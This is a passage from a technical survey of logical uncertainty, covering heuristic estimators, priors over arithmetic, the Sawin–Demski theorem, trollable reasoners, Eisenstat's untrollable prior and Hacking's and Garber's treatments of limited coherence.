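Mathematicians also estimate quantities they have never observed by combining probabilities for the parts. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can assume they are independent, multiply their probabilities, and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so applying the same assumption again gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many twin primes.

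The two events are connected. For instance, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. But for the pair x and x + 1, the same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. A probability produced this way covers only "chance", the variation we would expect if the assumptions were right. It leaves out the possibility that someone will notice a connection. A number theorist who gave a conjecture 0.9 would normally mean that number to cover both.

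Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, which had 105 pages, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a good argument, people can easily find one for whatever conclusion they already expect.

To supply such a definition, they look for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It should have six properties:

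- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate for aX + bY is a times its estimate for X plus b times its estimate for Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, it never estimates X below 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to connect X and Y, its estimate for XY is the product of its estimates for X and Y.

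The first three keep the rules of coherence, but only for facts that somebody has pointed out. A sentence can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator must return 1 once it has a proof of the sentence, but it may return anything before then. Likewise, the probabilities of two incompatible sentences add correctly once the estimator has a proof that they are incompatible. An estimator that gives 2 for "2" need not give 4 for "2 × 2" until it is given the multiplication as an argument. The number theorist's 0.9 for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990 is therefore allowed, and so is 1/10 for a digit of π.

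Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not include the property that a valid argument always improves the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows why with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. With no information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A valid proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the true total of 78. After twenty such proofs, one for each digit, the estimate reaches 78.

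A good estimator should at least be unable to predict which way new arguments will move its estimates. The 2024 paper expresses this as *iterated estimation*, which says that, given a few arguments, the estimate of "what I would estimate with more arguments" should equal the present estimate. Before anyone works out the first digit, the best guess about the next estimate is 90. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner satisfies the corresponding law automatically, but an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by treating questions about its own outputs as a special case. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) asks whether the comparison with ordinary expectations is right, since an estimator isn't supposed to discover facts about a program, including itself, unless an argument supplies them.

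The 2024 paper therefore also considers *accuracy*, which requires errors to average out over a known collection of problems. This is harder to satisfy without estimating well, but it may take too much computation. For one natural task, estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, the paper shows that computing an accurate estimator of a simple, linear form is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle.

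Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to use such estimates to understand neural networks. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a turn to a more specific goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The conjecture behind it, which *Low probability estimation* calls the "matching sampling principle", is that one can estimate anything from the structure of the problem at least as well as by sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights, using a method from the 2022 paper. ARC has thus given up the search for a general theory of coherent guessing, at least for now, to pursue a goal that it can check.

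Assuming that instances are independent can give general laws very low probabilities. If we treat "for all n, F(n)" as an endless conjunction and multiply the probabilities of the instances, almost every such sentence gets probability 0, as Christiano and colleagues note in 2022. But some general claims get a substantial probability. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data into strings of 256 bits, and each 256-bit input has a chance of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the claim that none of them does so gets a probability of about 0.37. A law with infinitely many instances can also get a positive probability if the chance of an exception falls fast enough as n grows. Starting from n = 2, the law has probability 1/2 if the chance of an exception at n is 1/n², but probability 0 if that chance is 1/n.

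### From black ravens to all ravens

Ravens are a traditional example in the philosophy of induction. Suppose a prior treats the ravens in an infinite sequence as independent, each black with probability p below 1. The Gaifman condition then gives "all ravens are black" probability 0, as it does "every toss lands heads" under the fair-coin prior, and observing any finite number of black ravens leaves it at 0. This is true even for p = 0.999, which already puts the chance of ten thousand black ravens in a row below 1 in 20,000.

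Now suppose instead that the law starts with some positive probability w, and that the prior meets the Gaifman condition. After n black ravens, the probability of the law is

P(all are black | the first n are black) = w / P(the first n are black)

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator approach w as n grows, so the fraction approaches 1. After enough black ravens, the reasoner becomes arbitrarily close to certain of the law, however small w was. Hutter and colleagues prove this convergence for priors that meet the Gaifman condition and their weaker form of non-dogmatism. They connect this weaker condition with a principle of the economist and mathematician Antoine Cournot, that an event singled out in advance and given probability 0 will not happen.

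How quickly confidence grows depends on which other possibilities the reasoner considers plausible. The table compares four priors after forty black ravens. The prior in the last row spreads the 0.9 over possible positions of the first exception, so that raven n, counting from 0, is the first exception with probability 0.9/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Prior | Next raven is black | All ravens are black |
|---|---|---|
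| Independent, each black with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unknown proportion of black ravens, all values equally likely | 0.976 | 0 |
| 0.1 on "all are black", 0.9 on independent fair coins | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.1 on "all are black", 0.9 on a first exception somewhere | 0.996 | 0.82 |

The second row shows that a reasoner can learn to expect black ravens and still reject the law. Under that prior, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks to 0 as n grows.

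Leonhard Euler's formula n² + n + 41 shows why the difference between the last two rows matters in mathematics. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². After checking the first 40 values, a reasoner with the third prior would have assigned a probability of only about 1 in 120 billion to the formula ever failing to give a prime. A reasoner with the fourth prior would have assigned 18%. Optimism about a law is safer when the prior also gives some probability to laws that hold for a while and then fail.

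Both of these priors are easy to compute if the reasoner follows only the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", plus an explicit rule that the law implies its instances. The same is true for any finite list of laws.

Under a prior that lacks the Gaifman condition, the probability of a law can stay bounded below 1 however many confirming instances are observed, even if the prior gives every law a positive probability. Take the Demski prior over PA, with the predicate B added to the language, and this sentence: "Raven n is black exactly when n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, and some number does encode such a proof." PA does not refute the sentence, so it has positive probability. Since PA proves that 0 encodes no such proof, and the same for 1, 2 and so on, the sentence implies that every raven anyone will ever examine is black, but also that some raven isn't. Observing black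 ravens therefore can't lower the sentence's probability, so the probability of "all ravens are black" stays below some fixed number less than 1.

The problem is simpler for arithmetic itself. A logician whose prior is coherent over PA and assigns Con(PA) a probability of 0.7 is already certain of every instance of Con(PA), so checking more instances does not change that probability.

### Trusting every true Π1 law

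Imposing the full Gaifman condition on arithmetic would remove the logician's doubt, but it would also give every true sentence probability 1, and no program can approximate the resulting probabilities. A natural compromise is to require confidence only in true Π1 sentences, the laws whose instances a program can check. A program can handle these sentences on their own by accepting each one until it finds a counterexample, and its classification of each will eventually be correct.

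Will Sawin and Abram Demski found at a workshop in July 2013 that the compromise has a price. MIRI's *New report* summarises their theorem. If a reasoner's probability for every true Π1 sentence converges to 1 as it sees more examples, and the probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short, true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. (A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that F(n, m)", like the twin prime conjecture.)

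We can prove a version of this from three conditions. Suppose a program produces a series of guesses for each sentence, and that:

1. The guesses for every true Π1 sentence approach 1.
2. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, and the guesses for φ approach 1, then so do the guesses for ψ.
3. The guesses for φ and ¬φ add up to a number that approaches 1.

Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence χ that PA proves equivalent to "for every k, the guess for χ falls below 1/k at some stage after k". This is a Π2 sentence. Suppose χ is false. Then for some k, the guess for χ is at least 1/k at every stage after k. That fact is a true Π1 sentence, so the guesses for it approach 1. It implies ¬χ, so the guesses for ¬χ also approach 1 and those for χ approach 0. This contradicts the guesses for χ staying at or above 1/k. So χ is true, which means the program's guesses for it come arbitrarily close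 to 0 infinitely often.

The problem extends beyond one odd sentence. The same reasoning shows that the guesses for every false Π2 sentence approach 0, because a false Π2 sentence has a counterexample that is a true Π1 fact. If the guesses for every true Π2 sentence eventually stayed above, say, 0.01, a program could check whether the current guess is above 0.005 and eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence. Computability theory shows that no such program exists.

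If the guesses must also settle for every sentence, as they do for a prior that is computable in the limit, the three conditions contradict one another. We can turn the guesses for each sentence into a verdict that starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the guess rises above 2/3, and changes back when it falls below 1/3. If the guesses settle, so does the verdict. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the verdict on D settles on 'no'".

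- If the verdict settles on "no" after stage T, then "the verdict on D is 'no' at every stage after T" is a true Π1 sentence that implies D. The guesses for D approach 1, and the verdict changes to "yes".
- If the verdict settles on "yes", a similar Π1 sentence implies ¬D. The guesses for D approach 0, and the verdict changes to "no".

Every prior that is coherent over PA and computable in the limit gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. The Demski prior over PA does this to every true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove, because it gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, including the negations of these Π1 sentences.

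Someone who wants to encode optimism about general laws can give any particular true Π1 law a probability as close to 1 as they like, or add it as an axiom, without running into either result. If they add a false one, a counterexample will eventually expose the mistake. But they cannot extend this trust to all true Π1 laws and also have probabilities that converge. If they insist on trusting all of them, their probabilities for some Π2 claims will be badly wrong infinitely often, with no counterexample to expose the error.

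It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary mathematics. The sentence χ is about the program's own guesses, and the argument does not imply that a familiar claim such as the twin prime conjecture must get a low probability. One can make χ an axiom, but the guesses then come from a different program, which gets another sentence of the same kind wrong.

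## Do prior beliefs survive the arrival of proofs?

A number theorist's probabilities have to change as colleagues prove theorems, and the standard way to change them is to condition on each new theorem using Bayes' rule. One attractive plan is to start from a computable prior that respects only "and", "or" and "not", then learn the rest of mathematics one theorem at a time. The 0.9 for Fermat's Last Theorem would be a starting point, which the reasoner would update after each new theorem using the prior's conditional probabilities.

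In 2016 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant found a serious flaw in this plan. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains that someone who chooses which theorems to announce, and never says anything false, can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided claim as close to 0 or 1 as they like. The post calls such a reasoner "trollable".

### How true theorems can mislead

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.9 to Fermat's Last Theorem and 1/2 to every equation they haven't checked, and treats all these claims as independent. Someone then announces a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem implies 123 × 457 = 56,211. PA proves this implication because it proves the equation, and every statement implies a theorem.

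Before the announcement, the reasoner gave 0.45 to "Fermat is true and so is the equation", 0.45 to "Fermat is true and the equation is false", and 0.1 to "Fermat is false". The announcement rules out the second possibility, which lowers Fermat's probability from 0.9 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and halves its odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1. A second announcement, about another unchecked equation, lowers the probability to 0.69, and a third lowers it to 0.53. After ten, the odds are 9:1,024 and the probability is below 0.01, even though the equations are unrelated to Fermat.

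The same trick works in the other direction. "If Fermat's Last Theorem is false, then 123 × 457 = 56,211" is also a theorem, and announcing it halves the odds against Fermat's Last Theorem. Fourteen such announcements, each with a new equation, would raise its probability from below 0.01 to above 0.99.

The fair coins are not essential. Let P be any computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives every theorem of PA a positive probability, and let φ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. We need a theorem ψ for which P(ψ | φ) is at most 1/2. Conditioning P on φ gives another computable, propositionally coherent prior. Under any such prior, the probability that the first n theorems of PA are all true falls towards 0 as n grows, since otherwise a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences. So the conjunction of the first n theorems will serve as ψ if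 n is large enough. Updating on "φ implies ψ" removes the cases where φ is true and ψ is false, and leaves the cases where φ is false alone:

new odds of φ = P(φ ∧ ψ) / P(¬φ) = P(ψ | φ) × old odds ≤ ½ × old odds

The updated assignment is still computable and propositionally coherent, so the announcer can repeat the step. Applying the step to ¬φ raises the probability of φ.

The published proof, which the post credits mainly to Garrabrant, finds ψ in a slightly different way. If no suitable ψ existed, testing whether P(ψ | φ) is above 1/2 would separate theorems from refutable sentences. A program that only approximates probabilities may never finish this test if the probability is exactly 1/2, and using a long conjunction avoids this problem.

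The conjunction also shows how easy the manipulation is. With n large enough, P(ψ | φ) is below 1/1,000, and a single announcement has the same effect as ten. The announcer doesn't need to look for a suitable ψ. They can go through the theorems of PA in order and announce that φ implies each one. After n announcements the odds of φ are P(φ and the first n theorems) / P(¬φ), which falls towards 0 as n grows. The announcer can be much slower than the reasoner and can publish the schedule in advance.

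A reasoner can defend a belief in φ by proving each ψ before "φ implies ψ" is announced, because the announcement then adds no information. This defense requires the reasoner to stay ahead of the announcer forever. Proving ψ after the announcement can also restore the belief. In the fair-coin example, a reasoner whose probability had fallen to 0.82 would return to 0.9 after checking the multiplication.

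Each update looks sensible on its own. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who finds that conclusion incredible may reasonably become less sure of the axiom. The problem arises when people hear only the surprising consequences of a statement, or only those of its negation. A reader of the post suggested that if every "φ implies ψ" were followed by a matching "¬φ implies ψ", the probability would only fluctuate within a range. That is true, but someone has to supply the matching implications.

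The announcer may have no malicious intent, or may be the reasoner itself, since a reasoner who searches for proofs also meets theorems in some order. The post's main concern is that reasoners may mislead themselves in this way. The problem also affects decidable claims, since the probability of a conjecture that PA refutes can rise above 0.99 before anyone finds the refutation.

### Updating on the existence of a proof

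Someone who reads a proof of t learns that t is true and that t is provable. Demski had earlier proposed priors for a reasoner who updates on the second fact. This reasoner trusts PA's proofs, so "PA proves t" implies t. The rules for this kind of trust form a *provability logic* called GLS, and a program can decide what follows from them. A prior can therefore satisfy GLS and still be computable. The reasoner is certain of Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, because if PA proved 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true.

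The announcer can still manipulate this reasoner through the claim "PA does not refute φ". The announcer now says "PA proves that φ implies ψ", where ψ is again a theorem.

- If PA refutes φ, it proves that φ implies anything at all, so the announcement was bound to be true.
- If PA does not refute φ, the announcement can be true only if PA does not refute ψ either, since a refutation of ψ would then give a refutation of φ.

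By the same kind of argument as before, there is a theorem ψ such that, in the second case, the reasoner assigns probability at least 1/2 to PA refuting ψ. The announcement therefore at least halves the odds of "PA does not refute φ". The probability of φ can never exceed the probability of that claim, because this reasoner believes that PA refutes only falsehoods. So repeated announcements drive the probability of φ towards 0 as well.

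This version of the trick works on fewer sentences. Lowering the probability of φ requires the reasoner to think that PA might refute φ, and raising it requires the reasoner to think that PA might prove φ. The trick therefore fails on any sentence the reasoner already knows to be undecidable. But a reasoner with a computable prior can't come to recognise every undecidable sentence, so the trick always works on some of them. The post shows how to add theorems to any sequence of announcements so that the probabilities of these sentences swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1.

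Dropping Bayes' rule would avoid the problem, but Demski was reluctant to drop it. A reasoner's conditional probabilities express what they now think they should believe after seeing a proof, so if they plan to update some other way, they have a reason to change the plan.

### Asking how the theorem was chosen

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem is ignoring where the information comes from. For example, you learn a lot about a ball pit if somebody draws ten balls at random and all of them are red, but very little if they were looking for red ones.

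The Monty Hall puzzle is the standard example. A car is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and always opens an empty door that you didn't choose, opens door 3. The correct probability for door 1 is now 1/3, assuming that the host picks at random when both other doors are empty. You get this answer by conditioning on "the host opened door 3", but conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" gives 1/2. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) calls the three possible positions of the car the *naive space*. The *sophisticated space* also describes what the host would have done in every situation.

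The same correction keeps the probability of Fermat from falling. Suppose the reasoner knows that the announcer checks an equation and, if it is right, announces that Fermat implies it. The announcement then had probability 1/2 whether or not Fermat is true. The case where Fermat is true gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the case where it is false gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of Fermat stays at 0.9. The drop to 0.82 came from assuming that the announcer would make the announcement whenever Fermat is false.

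This requires knowing the announcer's habits, and often nobody does. *Updating Probabilities* observes that the naive space in van Fraassen's *Private Benjamin* puzzle has only four elements, while the sophisticated one must cover everything headquarters could have said and when. Sometimes the need for the larger space becomes clear only after the fact. The paper also proves that minimising relative entropy in the naive space gives the wrong answer except in trivial cases, which is a further reason to use the method to choose a prior and not to revise one.

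Suppose a reasoner believes that everything the announcer says is true, and gives each theorem of PA a probability above 2/3 of eventually being announced. Then it gives each theorem a probability above 2/3 of being true and each refutable sentence a probability below 1/3. A program that computed these probabilities would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So a computable reasoner can't both completely trust an announcer who works through all of PA and forecast well what that announcer will eventually say.

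Heuristic estimators, which combine informal arguments into a best guess, have a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues found in 2022 that someone who chooses the arguments can reliably make the estimate worse than a naive guess. For example, an estimator might be asked for the sum of twenty unknown numbers, ten equal to +1 and ten equal to −1, and guess 0 for each number until it receives a calculation of its value. If it receives only the ten calculations that give +1, it estimates the sum as 10, although the naive guess of 0 was correct.

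The 2022 paper contrasts this with proofs, which it says bring you closer to the truth wherever they come from. That is true of proofs that narrow the range in which a quantity can lie, but the Fermat example shows that it is false for the probabilities of a computable Bayesian reasoner. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues still listed cherry-picked arguments as a main challenge. One idea they mention is "surprise accounting", which penalises an argument for each computation it presents. It would not stop a cherry-picked argument from distorting the estimate, but it would help people search for short arguments that explain a quantity instead of calculating it piece by piece.

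### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a computable prior, which Sam Eisenstat found in 2018, that avoids the unlimited swings and still updates by Bayes' rule. It uses the same procedure as the Demski prior, except that it discards a sentence only if a truth table shows a conflict with those already kept. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the resulting sequence as the order in which somebody announces sentences. When a theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on "this sentence came next" instead of on the sentence itself.

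Each draw depends on the earlier ones only through the consistency test, so the updated prior is the same procedure continued from the sentences announced so far. Adding an axiom at the start and conditioning on it gave different answers with the original Demski prior, but they are the same operation under Eisenstat's reading.

For example, suppose φ, several unrelated theorems ψ₁, ψ₂, … and all their negations have equal weights, so φ starts at 1/2. The announcer then says "φ implies ψ₁". The first draw that matters is equally likely to be φ, ¬φ, ψ₁ or ¬ψ₁. Drawing φ makes φ true, drawing ¬φ or ¬ψ₁ makes it false, and drawing ψ₁ satisfies the implication and leaves φ at 1/2. The probability of φ is now (1 + 0 + 0 + ½)/4 = 0.375. After n such announcements it is (1 − 2^-(n+1))/(n + 1). The table compares these values with those of a reasoner who treats the claims as independent fair coins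 and conditions on each implication.

| Announcements | Fair coins, conditioning on the implication | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The probability in the last column still falls, but it can't fall forever, because infinitely many sentences cannot share equal weights. Suppose the announcements so far neither establish nor rule out φ by truth table. The chance that φ is the very next sentence is μ(φ) divided by the total weight of the sentences that are still allowed. That total is at most 1, so the chance is at least μ(φ). Hence P(φ) ≥ μ(φ). The same reasoning gives P(¬φ) ≥ μ(¬φ). One of the two eventually appears in the sequence, so their probabilities add up to 1, and

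μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ)

These bounds hold whatever the announcer has said and in whatever order. The reasoner only has to update as if the announcer drew sentences at random, whether or not it does.

The prior is also computable, because a truth table can check each draw for consistency and the reasoner can work out in advance how many draws make it almost certain that φ or ¬φ has appeared. With the Demski prior, a truth table can't check the draws for consistency.

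### Why the order stops mattering

Under Eisenstat's prior, every probability converges, whereas a probability that only stayed between two bounds could keep swinging forever. For any sentence φ, there is a finite set of sentences, including φ and ¬φ, such that all the sentences outside it have a combined weight of less than a thousandth of μ(φ). As long as φ is undecided, there is a probability above 0.999 that the procedure will draw φ before it draws any sentence outside the set, so the outside sentences can hardly affect the probability of φ.

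Within the set, an announcement matters only when it rules out a combination of truth values. A set of k sentences has at most 2ᵏ combinations, and the announcer can rule out each of them only once. After the announcer has ruled out the last combination it ever will, the probability of φ can move by no more than about 0.001. A larger set makes this limit smaller, so the probability converges.

The limit depends on which sentences the announcer eventually states, but not on their order. If the announcer eventually states every theorem of PA, the limit is the Demski prior over PA with the same weights, and so is coherent over PA. A finite set of sentences conflicts with PA exactly when PA proves that they cannot all be true. Once the announcer has stated that theorem, a truth table can detect the conflict.

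The reasoner's initial weights survive the arrival of proofs. They fix the final probability of every undecidable sentence, and an announcer can only delay the result. We can't generally say how long the delay may last, because no prior that is coherent over PA has a computable error bound.

### The cost of protecting a belief

For most sentences, Eisenstat's bounds are extremely wide. The probability of a sentence with weight 2⁻²⁰ can fall to about one in a million, and if its negation has the same weight, it can rise to about 0.999999. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. An announcer can push the probability of nearly any other sentence below 0.01 while staying within the bounds.

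Large swings can still happen, so the bounds are not merely pessimistic. Suppose φ is long and has a tiny weight, while ψ₁ to ψ₁₀ are short theorems that the reasoner hasn't seen. The procedure will nearly always settle the ten short sentences with fair coins before it reaches φ or ¬φ. After the announcer says that φ implies each of them, φ comes out true only if all ten coins and its own coin come up "true". Its probability falls from 1/2 to about 1 in 2,000, which is lower than the 1 in 1,000 of the fair-coin reasoner in the table. The swings must eventually stop, but until then they can be as large as the fair-coin reasoner's.

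A reasoner can protect a belief by giving it more weight, but the total weight is limited. As with the Demski prior, guaranteeing Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of at least 0.6 takes 0.6 of the total. Keeping ten separate conjectures between 0.05 and 0.95 takes 0.05 for each conjecture and 0.05 for each negation, which uses all of it. Protecting several claims through their conjunction takes less weight, because drawing "A and B and C" settles all three at once. But if someone refutes C, the procedure can no longer draw the conjunction, and A and B lose that protection too.

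The reasoner also uses the weights to forecast what the announcer will say next. A reasoner who gives Fermat a weight of 0.6 expects at least a 60% chance of hearing it in the next announcement, even after a thousand announcements about other things. Eisenstat's prior follows the advice to model the source of one's evidence, but its model is fixed, so a reasoner who uses it never learns that an announcer favours one side. For the same reason, the reasoner learns little from honest patterns. After the announcer has confirmed a thousand instances of a law, the reasoner treats the next instance as before, unless the announced sentences connect the instances by truth table.

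### Learning the rules behind the announcements

Later in 2018, in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel proposed an extension that could learn such patterns. The modified Demski prior learns them by drawing programs that print lists of sentences, but waiting for φ to appear on such a list would make Eisenstat's prior uncomputable. Appel therefore draws programs, called *constraints*, that each read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a fixed time limit.

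Consistency by truth table is one such constraint. Trust in a calculating program can be another: it rejects any list that contains both "the program's output on input n is φ" and ¬φ. Appel's procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw a constraint at random and add it to a pool if it accepts the history of announcements so far and keeps to the time limit.
2. Draw a sentence φ, with φ and ¬φ equally likely.
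3. Test every constraint in the pool on the history followed by φ and on the history followed by ¬φ. Discard those that run out of time or reject both.
4. Compare the total weight of the constraints that accept only φ with the total weight of those that accept only ¬φ. Add φ or ¬φ to the history with probabilities in that proportion, and discard the constraints on the losing side.

If constraints with a total weight of 0.03 accept only φ and constraints with a total weight of 0.01 accept only ¬φ, the procedure adds φ with probability 0.75. (The published code does not define what happens when neither side has any constraints, but a fair coin seems the natural choice.) An earlier version settled every disagreement with a fair coin, so whenever true and false constraints disagreed, the reasoner would have been wrong half the time forever.

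A false constraint drops out once it rejects a real theorem, while the true constraints remain, and Appel expects them to dominate in the end. A reasoner could presumably express a prior belief in a pattern by giving the matching constraint a high weight, and evidence could then confirm or eliminate it. This would be a better use of limited weight than protecting conjectures one at a time.

Appel labels the main claims "handwaving", including that a program can approximate the probabilities in a known time and that the prior learns every true constraint that is quick enough to check. The prior also makes some odd predictions. Because the pool of constraints keeps growing, it predicts that the future will obey more rules than the past. A constraint that fails only in very rare cases can stay in the pool for a long time, so the prior also predicts that some rules will hold for a long time and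 then fail. Constraints can also depend on the order of the sentences, so Eisenstat's argument that order stops mattering no longer applies.

Appel also hoped to replace full truth-table consistency with something weaker, because truth tables for complicated sentences can take a very long time to compute and real reasoners are uncertain about them. The suggested constraint rejects a list only if it contains some premises, the statement that they imply ¬φ, and φ itself. But suppose a list contains a, "a implies ¬φ", b, and "b implies ¬¬φ". These four sentences conflict, yet the constraint does not reject the list until φ comes up. Adding either φ or ¬φ then violates the constraint, so the procedure discards the list. Appel concluded in an update that the prior would become nearly certain that this rule would one day stop applying, however well it had worked.

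The update proposes letting the procedure halt at such a point and rescaling the probabilities of φ and ¬φ so that they sum to 1. Appel reports that a program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promises a proof.

Appel also doubts that the method can easily handle predictions about sequences of observations. The method is computable only because φ or ¬φ almost certainly appears by a time that the reasoner can calculate. For a hard conjecture, a sensible reasoner may expect to see neither for an astronomically long time.

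## Can coherence be required only of the sentences a reasoner is considering?

Eisenstat's prior becomes coherent over PA only in the limit, after an announcer has stated every theorem. Philosophers have mostly asked which probabilities a reasoner should have before that point, given what the reasoner has worked out so far. If coherence applied only to what the reasoner has worked out, the reasoner could hold a prior belief about a theorem without being incoherent.

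The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than they could win. Let O be the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd". Five of the ten possible digits are odd, so most people would give O a probability of 0.5, but coherence over PA allows only 0 or 1.

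### Coherence with what a person knows

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. The usual coherence conditions depend on what the theory proves, and Hacking makes them depend on what the person knows. Adapted to mathematical sentences, the conditions become:

(1) If the person knows that φ is a theorem, then P(φ) = 1.

(2) If the person knows that φ and ψ are incompatible, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

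Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may therefore give O probability 0.5. They know that O and ¬O are incompatible and that one of them is true, so they must also give ¬O 0.5. If they later calculate that the digit is odd, they must raise the probability of O to 1, but the earlier 0.5 was not a mistake, and a bookie who knew no more than they did could not have exploited it.

The change also makes it possible to work out when a calculation is worth doing. Suppose there is a $1 prize for saying correctly whether the digit is odd. Someone who assigns probability 0.5 to its being odd can expect 50 cents from guessing, so a reliable calculation is worth up to another 50 cents. A fully coherent person is already certain of the answer and would pay nothing for the calculation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) describe a case in which Moriarty will set off a bomb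 unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable, but under standard decision theory even that small effort is wasted.

Dogramaci (2018) builds on Hacking's proposal with norms for how probabilities should change during reasoning. On this view, a person has to respect a logical fact only once they know it to be one. This fits how confidence can grow during a proof. Someone filling in a four-row truth table may become more confident that a sentence is a tautology as each row comes out true, although a fully coherent person would have been certain before the first row.

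Hacking's rule does not specify what to do when a newly discovered relation conflicts with existing beliefs. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.9 to Fermat's Last Theorem and 0.2 to its case for cubes, then notices that the first implies the second. The reasoner could restore coherence by raising the 0.2, lowering the 0.9, or both. If they had treated the claims as independent, conditioning on the implication would give about 0.64 for Fermat's Last Theorem and 0.71 for cubes. But the independence assumption was wrong, so they have little reason to trust those numbers.

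### Giving an implication its own probability

A reasoner may also be uncertain whether an implication holds. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), represents this uncertainty by adding a new basic sentence, "A ⊢ B", for "A entails B". The probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", with the new sentence as an unanalysed unit, and they obey one further condition:

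P(A ∧ B ∧ (A ⊢ B)) = P(A ∧ (A ⊢ B))

So if A and "A ⊢ B" are both certain, B must be certain too.

To apply this to the digit, let M be a finite list of facts about arithmetic and the definition of π that is enough to calculate any digit. The reasoner is certain of M and knows that a calculation would prove either O or ¬O, so P(M ⊢ O) and P(M ⊢ ¬O) add up to 1. Garber's condition makes O at least as probable as "M ⊢ O", and ¬O at least as probable as "M ⊢ ¬O". The probability of O therefore equals the probability that M entails it, and both can be 0.5.

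A conjecture's probability can differ from the probability that the axioms prove it. If a number theorist assigns 0.8 to "the axioms prove Fermat" and 0.05 to "the axioms refute Fermat", the remaining 0.15 is the probability that the axioms leave the question open, so Fermat's own probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95.

Garber wanted to explain how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if E, the statement of the shift, already has probability 1, conditioning on it cannot change the probability of H, general relativity. Garber's answer is that Einstein's calculation taught physicists that H entails E.

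Treating "H ⊢ E" as a separate unit is essential here, because it can then be uncertain even when E is certain. In the truth-table sense, "H implies E" means "H is false or E is true", so it already had probability 1 when E did, and discovering it would change nothing.

Whether the discovery supports H depends on the prior. Suppose the reasoner gives H probability 0.2, and gives "H ⊢ E" probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Learning "H ⊢ E" then raises H to 0.33. If the 0.6 and 0.3 are swapped, H falls to 0.11. Garber's condition allows both priors, so anyone who thinks Einstein's calculation should have raised everybody's confidence needs a further argument about which priors are reasonable.

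The condition also barely constrains what "⊢" means. It would still hold if "A ⊢ B" were another way of writing B. One can add more rules, such as that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Such rules restrict how the new sentences combine without making every true entailment certain. But the reasoner has to choose them, and a rule that gave every true entailment probability 1 would bring back the original problem. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties and that no approach of this type can solve the puzzle about old evidence. This criticism concerns the application to old evidence and leaves open whether "A ⊢ B" is a useful way to record uncertainty about mathematics.

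### Coherence within a limited set

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences, which changes with the context. A proof then constrains the probabilities only if its steps belong to the set.

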